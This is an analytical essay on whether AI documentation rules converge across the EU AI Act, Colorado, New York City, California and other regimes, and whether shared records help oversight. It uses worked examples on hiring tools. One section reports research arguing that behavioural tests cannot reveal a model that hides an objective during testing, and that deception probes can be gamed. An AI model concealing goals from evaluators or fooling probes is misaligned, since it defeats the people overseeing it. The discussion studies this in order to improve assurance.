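# Are AI documentation requirements converging across jurisdictions, and does that make oversight better or worse?

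## What AI laws ask companies to write down, and what convergence means

AI documentation requirements oblige organisations to record facts about the AI systems they build or use, such as a system's purpose, its training data, its test results and what went wrong after release. Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies in Europe and the United States have written many such rules since about 2021, mostly independently of one another, so a company that works in several places describes the same system several times. People disagree about whether these requirements are converging on the same documents, and whether that would help or hinder the people who supervise AI.

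Suppose a company sells employers in Germany, Colorado and New York City software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. To sell in Germany, the company will have to compile a technical file before the product goes on sale and keep it available to the authorities for ten years (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). In Colorado, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires the company to give every employer a description of the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and to keep proof of its own compliance for three years. In New York City, the duty falls on the employer. It may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within one year of the use and the employer has made information about the audit public (NYC Department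 of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). The employer will presumably ask the company for help meeting these conditions.

From here on, a record is a defined document that a law, order or standard requires. A regime is a law, order, set of principles or standard, together with whoever enforces it. The developer (the "provider" in the EU Act) builds the system, and the deployer uses it on other people. In the example, the deployer is the employer.

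### What a record is for

The simplest use of a record is to inform the people who use a system. An employer in Denver has never seen the data behind its ranking software and cannot tell from the screen that the software handles, say, career gaps badly. The software's developer may know, and has to disclose it in the record.

An authority needs the record to check compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the EU technical file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to assess it. Some of this information exists nowhere else. An inspector can test a finished system for accuracy, but testing won't show who reviewed the training data or what the company decided when somebody raised a risk. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, make this point about audits of a company's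 governance.

Records also help determine who is responsible for harm. If a rejected job applicant in Colorado sues for discrimination, the developer is liable only to the extent that the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If the documentation rules out fully automatic rejection, liability may therefore fall on an employer who rejects people automatically. EU law has a related rule, which defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the developer specified in the instructions, sales material and technical file (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

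Finally, people who have to justify a design choice in writing may make it more carefully. The evidence for this is thin. Winecoff and Bogen, who read 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings, concede that little research links documentation directly to better outcomes. In one experiment they describe, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset raised ethical concerns unprompted more often than those who had none. But those without it often saw similar problems once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan.

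### The main kinds of record

The technical file gives the fullest account of a single system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, including design choices and the reasons for them; the origin, labelling and cleaning of training data; test reports; cybersecurity; and later changes. The deployer receives part of this information in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to cover the system's purpose, expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight arrangements.

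The deployer usually writes the impact assessment, which describes whom the system will affect in a particular setting, what harm they might suffer and what the deployer will do if it occurs. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires one mainly from public bodies and private firms that provide public services, so most private employers in Germany would not have to write one for a hiring tool.

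Developers of the most capable general-purpose models write other documents. A frontier safety framework is a company-wide statement of how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks from those models. A model report describes one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. US state laws call the published version of a model report a transparency report.

A company writes an incident report after something has gone wrong. The EU Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A management-system record documents how an organisation runs its processes, such as who approves a release, and need not include any facts about a given product's safety. A company writes a compliance report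 under an order after a regulator has taken action against it, to explain what it has done to obey.

### The regimes

The table shows the main regimes. FTC stands for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency; ISO stands for the International Organization for Standardization, and NIST for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| Regime | Legal force | Who must write | Who reads | Public? | Does the duty apply in December 2026? |
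|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | Developers; some deployers | Authorities, assessment bodies, deployers | Technical file: no | Not yet; hiring tools from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | Model developers | European Commission, developers who build on the model | Mostly no; a summary of training data is | Yes, since August 2025 |
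| Colorado, automated decisions | Binding | Developers and deployers | Deployers, affected people, attorney general | Mostly no | Not yet; from 1 January 2027 |
| New York City, hiring tools | Binding | Employers, through an auditor | Applicants, the city, anyone interested | Audit results: yes | Yes, since July 2023 |
| California, frontier models | Binding | Frontier developers | The public, state officials | Framework and transparency report: yes; incident reports: no | Yes, since January 2026 |
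| FTC orders | Binding on the company named | That company | FTC staff | Order: yes; compliance reports: generally no | Yes, for companies under an order |
| UK principles | Voluntary guidance for sector regulators | No general duty on companies | Sector regulators | Varies | No general duty |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Voluntary, though customers may insist | Organisations that want a certificate | Certification auditors | Certificate: usually; records: no | No legal duty |
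| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Organisations that adopt it | Mostly their own staff | Usually no | No legal duty |

New York State and Illinois have their own frontier laws, with much the same measures as California's. Of the three laws that the hiring-tool company faces, only New York City's already applies. The EU postponed its high-risk duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) that was updated this October. Colorado's act replaced a broader one from 2024, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay its start. Much of what follows therefore compares the wording of duties that nobody has yet had to file under.

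### Convergence and recognition

Convergence in documentation rules can mean at least three things. One is convergence in subject, where regimes require records about the same matters. The EU and Colorado do so to a fair extent, since both require written records of the intended use, training data, known limitations and human review. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, which compared eight policy frameworks in 2024, found the same pattern more widely. The frameworks often called for the same few documents but gave little detail about what belongs in them.

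Formats converge when regimes accept the same layout. In the EU, the Commission must produce a simplified technical form for smaller firms, and notified bodies, the organisations that assess products before sale, must accept it. Colorado prescribes no layout and requires only that a deployer can reasonably understand the documents, so the company could give its customers in Denver the instructions it wrote for Germany, with some additions. This is weak convergence, since Colorado accepts the European layout only because it would accept nearly any layout.

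Convergence of content, where regimes require the same facts, thresholds and evidence, is much harder to reach. For training data, the Colorado General Assembly required only the categories of data, "to the extent known". Annex IV requires developers to document the data's provenance and how it was obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. Both regimes have the same heading, but a developer might need one sentence under it for Colorado and twenty pages for Annex IV.

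*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article on the duties of public bodies, argues that the Act sets only a minimum for impact assessments and national authorities may demand more, while the duties on developers are the same across the Union. If that reading is right, two member states could apply the same law and still require rather different assessments.

Recognition means that one regime accepts a record made for another in place of its own. The two records need not be alike, and regimes with identical forms could still each require their own copy. Colorado's act contains several kinds of recognition, some stricter than others. A lender can send just the notice required by federal credit law, but only if that notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements. A school may use the channels it already has under federal student-records law. Insurers subject to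 the state's separate statute on algorithms and external data count as compliant in their insurance business, with no comparison of individual documents.

The EU has moved in a similar direction for AI in regulated products. After the 2026 amendment, the Commission may limit some of the Act's duties where listed product legislation protects people at least as well, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. These clauses all operate within one legal order or between a US state and the federal government. Nothing in Colorado's act lets a company substitute a European technical file for the documentation Colorado requires, even if the file contains more.

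### Depth

Two records on the same subject can differ greatly in what an outsider can check. The scale below measures this, using the hiring tool's record on bias as the example.

| Depth | What the regime requires | What the company writes about bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A bare statement | "We tested the system for bias." |
| 2 | Method and result | "We compared selection rates for 4,000 men and 4,000 women. The impact ratio for women was 0.8." |
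| 3 | Evidence that an outsider can rerun or inspect | The same figures, with the test data, the logs and a signed report |

Colorado's act is at depth 0 here. It requires developers to disclose known risks, which could include a bias they have found, but it does not require anyone to look for one. A rule that only required a company to declare whether it had run a test would be at depth 1.

New York City reaches 2. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes how auditors calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool puts forward, and the impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool puts forward 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8.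 A reader can dispute the ratio but needs the underlying data to recompute it.

The EU technical file lies between 2 and 3. Annex IV requires the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, the main characteristics of the test data, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An inspector can go through the logs line by line, but would also need the data and the system to rerun the test.

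How much detail people can see also depends on who they are. The German employer sees the instructions for use but not the file, and those instructions cover how the tool performs on particular groups only "when appropriate". A job applicant in New York can look up the audit results, but an applicant in Berlin will have no general access to the European file, even though it is fuller.

### Two rival claims about shared records

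Supporters of convergence argue that it would save work and let regulators compare systems. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, warns of an "inconsistent patchwork" and wants standard documents for general-purpose models, partly because they would make models from different countries easier to compare. Winecoff and Bogen's findings on working habits give the argument some support. People who write records under time pressure sometimes copy text from the documentation of other systems, which leaves the new record incomplete or wrong, and many do not know how much detail to give. A clear common form would help them judge the level of detail, and a company maintaining one file instead of five would have less reason to copy. An authority that receives the same fields from every vendor can also compare the answers and see which vendors left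 fields blank.

The opposing claim is that a shared record would include only what everyone accepts. All the regimes that will use a common form must agree to it, and whatever one of them does not already require is easy to leave out. Partnership on AI itself counts the lack of consensus on how to manage AI risks as a significant obstacle, so the set of requirements that all regimes could agree on today may be small. Winecoff and Bogen also caution that a single format may not serve any of its readers properly, and that fixed categories can oversimplify some risks and miss others. They mention a study in which practitioners added technical details to a standard form even after the researchers had told them not to, apparently because the form had no place for things they thought relevant.

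The two sides often have different documents in mind. One is a combined record, a single file with the most demanding version of every item any regime requires. The EU already prescribes something like it for AI in certain regulated products, where the manufacturer draws up one set of documentation with everything the AI Act and the product legislation require. The other is a common-core record, which holds only what all the regimes require, in the least detail any of them accepts. For the hiring tool, a combined record would contain Annex IV's test logs, New York's impact ratios and Colorado's list of known harmful uses. The company could start writing it now without anyone's agreement. A common core of just the EU and Colorado requirements would contain the intended uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations and some instructions for human review. It would omit the bias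 test, because Colorado does not require one.

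## What theory predicts when regulators share a record

A combined record and a common-core record can have the same headings but very different contents. We can measure the difference in an invented example. Three regimes, A, B and C, regulate the same developer and can require four items: training data, tests, known limits, and incidents since release. The table gives the depth each regime requires, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (evidence an outsider can rerun or inspect). Each unit of depth takes the developer one unit of work.

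| Item | A | B | C | Combined record | Common-core record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Known limits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Incidents | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

A developer who writes three separate files does 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 units of work. Much of that work is repeated because all three files describe the same data and tests. The combined record uses the deepest version of each item and takes 9 units. This saves the developer 7 units, and every regulator still receives everything its regime requires. The common-core record leaves out known limits, because B does not require them, and incidents, because A does not. It keeps only a bare statement on each of the other two items and takes 2 units.

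If the regimes keep their own rules but each agrees to accept any file that satisfies one of the others, the developer will submit the cheapest file, C's, everywhere for 4 units. Although neither A's nor B's legislature has changed the contents of its form, A's regulator will now get a sentence instead of rerunnable evidence about the training data, and B's will get a sentence instead of the incident logs.

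A shared format has no such effect by itself. If A, B and C adopt one form with four headings and change nothing else, the developer must still give A the full evidence on data and B the incident logs. The same blank form would fit both the 9-unit file and the 2-unit file. A form made only of tick boxes is an exception because it has no room for more than bare statements, but regimes that adopt one have in effect agreed on content.

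Recognition lowers depth here because nobody checks that the files' contents are equivalent. If A accepted a foreign file only when it was at least as deep as A's own on every item, A would reject C's file. If all three regimes applied this check, each would reject the other two regimes' files. The smallest file that all three would accept is the 9-unit combined record.

American company law offers a real case of recognition without that check. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how a company could take its charter from any US state and then do business in all the others. States competed for chartering fees by loosening their rules, and Delaware won with the rules that managers liked best. AI regimes don't collect such fees, so C may have little reason to cut its requirements below 4, but the drop from 16 units to 4 happens even if C never changes anything.

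This matters for a common argument for aligning AI rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google.org, defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. It lists several purposes, including stopping international firms from shopping around for a convenient regulator. Overlapping content would help with that, but if regulators recognised each other's documentation without requiring equivalent content, firms would have a new reason to shop around.

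### What the arithmetic leaves out

The cost figures are crude, and the conclusion depends on them. Depth is a ranking, and rerunnable evidence may cost far more than three times as much as a sentence. If depth 1 costs 1 unit, depth 2 costs 5 and depth 3 costs 50, three separate files cost 116 units and the combined record costs 106. Combining them then saves 9% instead of 44%, because the expensive parts were never duplicated. C's file still costs only 4 units, so a developer would gain little from a combined record and a great deal from recognition, and its lobbyists would probably push for recognition.

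The example also leaves out incentives. It assumes that the developer writes down what it knows, and that nobody has a reason to describe a weak test generously or to stop looking for problems that would have to go in the file.

C's regulator may also lack the staff to use the combined record. It asked for four sentences and may have hired accordingly, but it now receives full incident logs and data that someone could rerun. If no one reads this material, it is less useful to an inspector than four sentences that someone reads and questions.

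Finally, three regulators who each ask about testing in their own words might learn three different things, but a repeated question counts as waste in the arithmetic.

### Why records might rise towards the strictest regime

David Vogel, a political scientist, argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that liberal trade often strengthens health, safety and environmental rules, contrary to what critics of globalisation expected. In the mechanism known as the California effect, firms that export to a large, rich market with strict rules have to meet those rules. Once they have paid to adjust, they would rather make one product than two. They may then ask their own government to adopt the strict rules, so that local rivals have to pay as well.

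Vogel and Kagan give four conditions that make the effect likely: the rule governs the product rather than the production process, the strict market is large relative to the exporter's home market, complying costs little compared with the value of access to that market, and the exporter's main foreign market is significantly stricter than its home market.

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, applied the idea to the EU, called it the "Brussels effect" and gave a longer list of conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, institutions able to enforce its rules, a preference for strict rules, and targets that can't move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Even then, a rule spreads only if a firm's conduct is "non-divisible", meaning that law, technology or cost prevents the firm from doing one thing in Europe and another elsewhere. Mergers are legally non-divisible. When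 the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it. Working conditions are easy to divide, since a firm can give its European staff the holidays that EU law requires without giving them to staff elsewhere.

Bradford also describes a situation very like the combined record, in which one jurisdiction is stricter on one aspect of a problem and another is stricter on a different aspect. A firm that can't separate its markets may then meet a stricter mix of requirements than any single regulator set. In the example, A and B each require 6 units and the developer writes 9.

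Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this reasoning to the draft EU AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They judged it reasonably likely that companies would choose to provide the required documentation outside the EU, even where no other government copied the law. Once a developer has described a system's purpose, accuracy, performance across groups and likely failures to meet the EU's requirements, it can give the same description to customers elsewhere at little cost. Some customers would appreciate it and few would object. They thought risk management systems might spread too, because the cost of setting one up may be mostly fixed.

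They were less sure about hiring software. The traits that predict a good employee may differ between regions, so developers have a reason to train separate systems, and a file on the European system wouldn't describe the American one. Rules that favour local training data would also push developers towards separate systems. An international platform such as LinkedIn, however, would find it harder to separate its products.

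But documents are among the most divisible things a company produces. A developer can write the 9-unit file once, keep it in a European office, and send C its four sentences. Siegmann and Anderljung speculate about one reason to do something similar. If European risk procedures uncover a fault, an American court might conclude that the company had good reason to suspect the same fault in its American product, so some companies might keep their products and risk teams apart. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect companies to write to one standard than to disclose to one, and only disclosure directly benefits a regulator outside Europe.

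Their forecast also assumed, for simplicity, that a product which complies in the EU complies everywhere else. That assumption doesn't hold for records, since the European technical file for a hiring tool would lack the independent bias audit that New York City requires.

An older objection, which Vogel and Kagan discuss, is that the California effect may work only for products. Fritz Scharpf, whom they quote, pointed out that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, so foreign producers have no reason to install the controls. Within the EU, Jonathan Golub found that common rules on production were often lowest-common-denominator bargains that codified what most member states already did. Product rules more often rose towards the standards of the greener members.

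Much of what AI records describe is process, such as how the company labelled its data or who approved a release, which a buyer can't see in the finished system. But the EU makes the file a condition of sale, so AI records don't fit neatly on either side. The closest parallel in Vogel and Kagan's review is the European ban on fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, a process rule that Europe enforced by controlling access to its market. The ban strengthened the rules of Europe's trading partners, Canada's more than those of the United States. But when Europe banned hormone-treated beef, the United States kept its rules and lost the market, because changing them would have been expensive. Labour rights are also a matter of process, and Brian Greenhill and his co-authors found that a country's labour rights depended on those of its trading partners, not on how much it traded overall.

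If cost explains why the fur and beef cases turned out differently, shallow records should spread across jurisdictions more easily than deep ones. Reusing a page on known limits abroad adds almost no expense, while evidence that an outsider can reproduce requires staff, secure access and a willingness to show outsiders the data. The case studies in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* also suggest that the result may be mixed, since on balance they report both stricter standards and continued divergence.

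### Why fuller files might not mean safer systems

Market theories explain which rule a company follows, but they explain less about whether following it makes anyone safer. The economics of incentives gives more reason for pessimism about that. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and conversation, and to teach the narrow skills in the test.

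In the model, a worker divides effort between an unmeasured task, t₁, and a measured task, t₂. The cost to the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. The employer pays a bonus at rate α for measured results. The worker will do both tasks only if the employer rewards them equally at the margin. Nobody can measure t₁, so its reward is zero, and any positive α draws all the effort to t₂. If the job is worthless without t₁, the employer then gets nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case is a fixed wage with α = 0, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, provided the worker will put in some effort without a bonus.

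When the theory is applied to AI documentation, the regulator takes the employer's place. The measured task is the test section of the file, and the unmeasured task is the open-ended search for faults that no form mentions. The theory predicts that a company facing a fine for a poor test section will move engineers away from that search. This prediction depends heavily on what the regimes share. Under the common-core record, only data and tests count, so work on known limits and incidents should also decline. The combined record still counts all four items, so the decline should be limited to work the form doesn't cover. The theory is therefore a much stronger argument against common-core records than against shared records in general.

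The same model can also give the opposite result. Suppose that work on one task makes the other easier, so the cross-term C₁₂ of the cost function is negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus then rises, because rewarding the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one. An engineer who builds incident logs to satisfy B may well notice faults that no regulator asks about. I don't think anyone can tell from theory alone which of these cases describes an AI company.

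As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In an AI company, one group would fill in the file and another would look for unknown problems.

Sociologists have a different explanation for why a file might improve while nothing else does. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources and helps them survive. The structures may not suit the actual work, so organisations keep the two apart, a practice called decoupling. They add that confidence and good faith then replace inspection and evaluation. An AI company might hold monthly risk committee meetings and keep minutes while its engineers release models on dates they had already chosen. If several companies did this, their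 files could become more alike while a regulator learned little from them about how any of the companies works.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. In his account, organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, and the public gets reassurance that may have little to do with performance. This could easily happen with management-system records, which describe processes. A record that every regulator accepts would give companies a single target to prepare for.

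Both arguments depend on the reader having little direct access to the work. At depth 1, a company can freely decouple its file from its practice because nobody outside can tell. At depth 3, an inspector can rerun the test and is more likely to notice when the file no longer matches practice. Power's argument is also mainly an interpretation of how auditing spread, and it doesn't measure how the same organisations would have performed without audits.

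Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, went further and argued that company practice can change what the law means. American civil-rights statutes banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, and others copied them. Courts gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. An AI law that requires "reasonable" risk management leaves a similar gap, and a template that companies helped write would be a convenient way to fill it. Precise rules, such as New York City's formula for impact ratios, leave employers less to reinterpret. Where legislators know less than engineers, a rule based on company practice may be better than one legislators would have written alone.

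### One form, one blind spot

Suppose a hiring tool marks down people who return from parental leave. Three regulators each ask their own questions, and each has a 30% chance of finding the fault. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three use the same form and interpret the answers in the same way, the probability falls to 30%. If that form has no question about career gaps, the probability may be close to zero.

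Real regulators are less independent than this example assumes. Legislators copy one another's definitions, and the same few company employees probably answer all three sets of questions, so the true chance that separate forms catch the fault is below 66%. Regulators who pool their expertise might also write a better question than any of them would alone, although it would need to catch the fault 66% of the time to match three independent ones. One regulator's discovery protects people elsewhere only if that regulator tells the others.

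Faveri and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for rule-makers. Copying an existing rule makes the overall set of rules simpler, but it also makes that rule, and presumably its gaps, harder to change. An easy compromise would be a shared form to which each regulator adds a few questions of its own, changing them from time to time.

### Whether tests can support the claims at all

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that, for some of the most serious risks, even a deep record can't show whether a system is safe, contrary to the assumption made so far. They accept that behavioural tests, which give a model inputs and examine its outputs, can show that a model has a certain capability or that its bias stays within certain bounds. But they argue that these tests can't show the absence of a hidden objective, a goal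 that the model pursues without revealing it, because a model that conceals the goal during testing produces the same results as a model that never had it.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence, even when sound, doesn't support the claim. The depth scale measures only whether an outsider can check the evidence. A developer could reach depth 3 by handing over every prompt, output and log, and still have shown only that the model behaved well under test.

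Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect, for example, deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers needed access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't have under current laws.

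The core of this argument holds if the model hides its objective perfectly. If the model sometimes reveals it, tests provide some evidence. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes. If a model with one would also always pass, a clean result leaves the suspicion at 10%. If it would pass only one time in five, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 2%. So "cannot verify" is right if it means that tests cannot prove a model has no hidden objective, but too strong if it means that a regulator learns nothing from tests. The pass rate for models with hidden objectives is very hard to estimate for a real model. Evaluators can plant an objective in a model and see how often their tests find it, but an objective that arose by accident in training might be better hidden.

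The claim that governance "now demands" such proof has less support. Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks by comparing the model access that each one's evidence would require with the access outside evaluators have. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary text. They list the same access, behavioural tests plus documents, for the EU's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models and for California's frontier law, yet they rate the EU duties amber and the California law red. The red rating rests on their inference that a Californian transparency report implies claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. But by their own summary, the law explicitly requires developers to describe how they assessed catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents. They also wrongly state that the law has no civil penalties.

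They concede that many of these regimes may deliberately require an accountable process rather than proof of an outcome. If so, the laws do not require the impossible, and the danger is that readers will mistake a record of process for proof of safety.

Evidence from inside a model also has problems. A probe can give consistent results without having found the part of the model that matters, and a company could train a model to produce good probe results. Outsiders might run such checks in secure computing environments, which can handle mid-sized models but not yet the largest ones.

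A test that can't support a claim is as inadequate in three separate files as in one shared file, so none of this favours separate files. It does affect how a shared form should be organised. A single heading for "safety tests" would put a bias ratio next to an assurance that the model has no hidden goals, and a hurried reader might trust both equally. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that regimes separate these types of claim and require different evidence for each.

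### Predictions

The theories lead to different expectations about things that people can observe:

- If the Brussels effect extends to records, companies will give lenient regimes information that only a stricter regime requires. If they trim each record to the local minimum, it does not.
- Where a regime accepts foreign files without comparing their contents, companies will submit the cheapest file available. Where the contents must match, they will write something close to the combined record.
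- If Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers are a good guide, work on matters outside a shared form will decline after regulators adopt it. If that work improves, documentation and the search for faults help each other.
- If decoupling is common, companies with fuller files will perform no better than companies with thin ones, above all where nobody can inspect the evidence. Research on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, offers a test.
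- If Edelman's account carries over to AI, courts and regulators will begin to treat common company practice as what the law requires.
- If shared forms create shared blind spots, the faults that several regulators miss will mostly concern matters the form leaves out, and regulators with their own questions will find them sooner.
- If Seth and Sankarapu are right, evaluators who see only a model's outputs will keep missing hidden objectives that evaluators with internal access can find.

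## Comparing the laws on automated decisions: the EU, Colorado, California and Texas

The text of a law shows which records an authority can demand, who must produce them and roughly how detailed they must be, but not whether companies write them honestly or whether anyone reads them. Even the level of detail required can depend heavily on how a regulator interprets a phrase such as "to the extent known". The laws are so new that it's too early to answer these questions from practice. Texas's act has applied since January 2026. Colorado's and California's duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, and the EU's duties on hiring tools begin in December 2027.

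### The EU's file on a high-risk system

The developer will have to complete the technical file before selling its hiring tool in Germany. Annex IV lists the file's minimum contents in nine points, each of which applies only where relevant to the system. The table applies the amended text, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, to the hiring tool.

| Annex IV point | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
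| 1. General description | The tool's purpose and version, the software it works with, the forms in which the company sells it, the hardware it needs, the screens a recruiter sees, and the instructions for use |
| 2. Elements and development | How the company built the tool, including any bought-in model; what the ranking optimises for and why; assumptions about groups of applicants; trade-offs; training data; human oversight; planned changes; tests; cybersecurity |
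| 3. Monitoring and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of discrimination, and the input data the tool needs |
| 4. Metrics | Why the chosen measures of performance suit this tool |
| 5. Risk management | How the company finds and reduces risks |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the tool's life |
| 7. Standards | The harmonised standards the company followed or, where there are none, its own solutions in detail |
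| 8. Declaration | A copy of the company's formal statement that the tool complies |
| 9. After sale | How the company will evaluate the tool in use, with a monitoring plan |

Most of the checkable evidence, including the test logs and signed reports, comes under point 2. Point 4 is short but could be useful to a sceptical inspector, because it requires the developer to defend its choice of performance measure. For example, a developer might report that its tool agrees with experienced recruiters 90% of the time, but if those recruiters avoided people with career gaps, high agreement with them would be a fault.

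Point 7 may make some files less detailed, because a company that follows a harmonised standard can list it instead of describing in detail how it meets the requirements, as other companies must. So far only one of the planned standards, on quality management, has appeared.

The tool must also record events automatically throughout its life. Article 12 prescribes what these logs contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The developer of a hiring tool can choose what to log, as long as the entries help people identify risks and monitor the system. The developer and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the tool's purpose requires it. The technical file stays available for ten years. If an applicant complains after a year, an inspector may find a complete description of the tool but no record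 of how it ranked that person, unless the employer chose to keep logs longer or another law required it.

Developers also need a quality management system, with written policies and procedures on thirteen matters, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. These documents describe how the company works, so they could be complete and accurate even if the tool ranks people badly. Banks that comply with EU financial rules on internal governance count as meeting most of the thirteen requirements, but they must still follow the AI Act on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

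### Who reads the European documents

Under a procedure called internal control, the developer of a hiring tool checks its own file against the Act's requirements and declares that the tool complies. Nobody outside the company has to check the file before the tool is sold.

The Act's other procedure gives a notified body much more access. The body can see the training and test data, demand further tests and run its own if the developer's are inadequate. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model and its parameters. Hiring tools don't go through this procedure, although a national authority can later require the file, the logs and, where necessary, the datasets. In practice, the evidence on a hiring tool reaches depth 3 only if an authority decides to examine the tool.

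Some of the information will be public. The developer must register the tool in an EU database and include the instructions for use and a brief description of the tool's data and operating logic. An applicant in Berlin could look up the tool's expected accuracy, but not the tests behind that figure.

The Act also requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the tool at the workplace, and to tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. If a rejected applicant asks, the employer must clearly explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

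Companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must write a fundamental rights assessment, as public bodies must. If a city council bought the hiring tool, its assessment would describe:

- the hiring process in which it will use the tool;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific harms they might suffer;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
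- what the council will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The council would send the results to the authority on a standard template. None of the six parts requires a test, and the council may rely on an assessment the developer has already done. A private employer doesn't have to write this document but may need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's general privacy law. The AI Act requires the employer to use the developer's instructions when writing that assessment.

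### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties on hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties on high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk duties, a change the European Parliament presented as a way to avoid overlapping safety rules.

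Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of Regulation 2026/1744. A timeline from the European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the official text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, as EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms, and it appeared in the Journal on 24 July. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

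The amendment changes the documents only modestly. It opens the simplified technical form for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. A firm that uses the form must still cover every element of Annex IV, but the Commission's design of the form will determine how much depth the firm can leave out. If the form has a one-line box for bias testing, a smaller developer's record could fall from depth 2 to depth 1. The vendor's small size would not make an employer or applicant any safer. Quality management must also be in proportion to the firm's size, though the Act still requires the same level of protection.

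The amendment also reduces repetition in fundamental rights assessments. If a data protection assessment already covers a point, the deployer may refer to it or copy the relevant part, but must still write up any point it doesn't cover.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Her criticism is fair for the technical file, because Annex IV still has all nine points despite the long delay.

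### Colorado's narrower records

Colorado's legislature went further and replaced its 2024 act before it applied. The new act drops three of the old act's requirements. Developers would have had to publish an inventory of their systems' uses and report known discrimination risks to the attorney general and deployers within 90 days, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm. Deployers would have had to write impact assessments.

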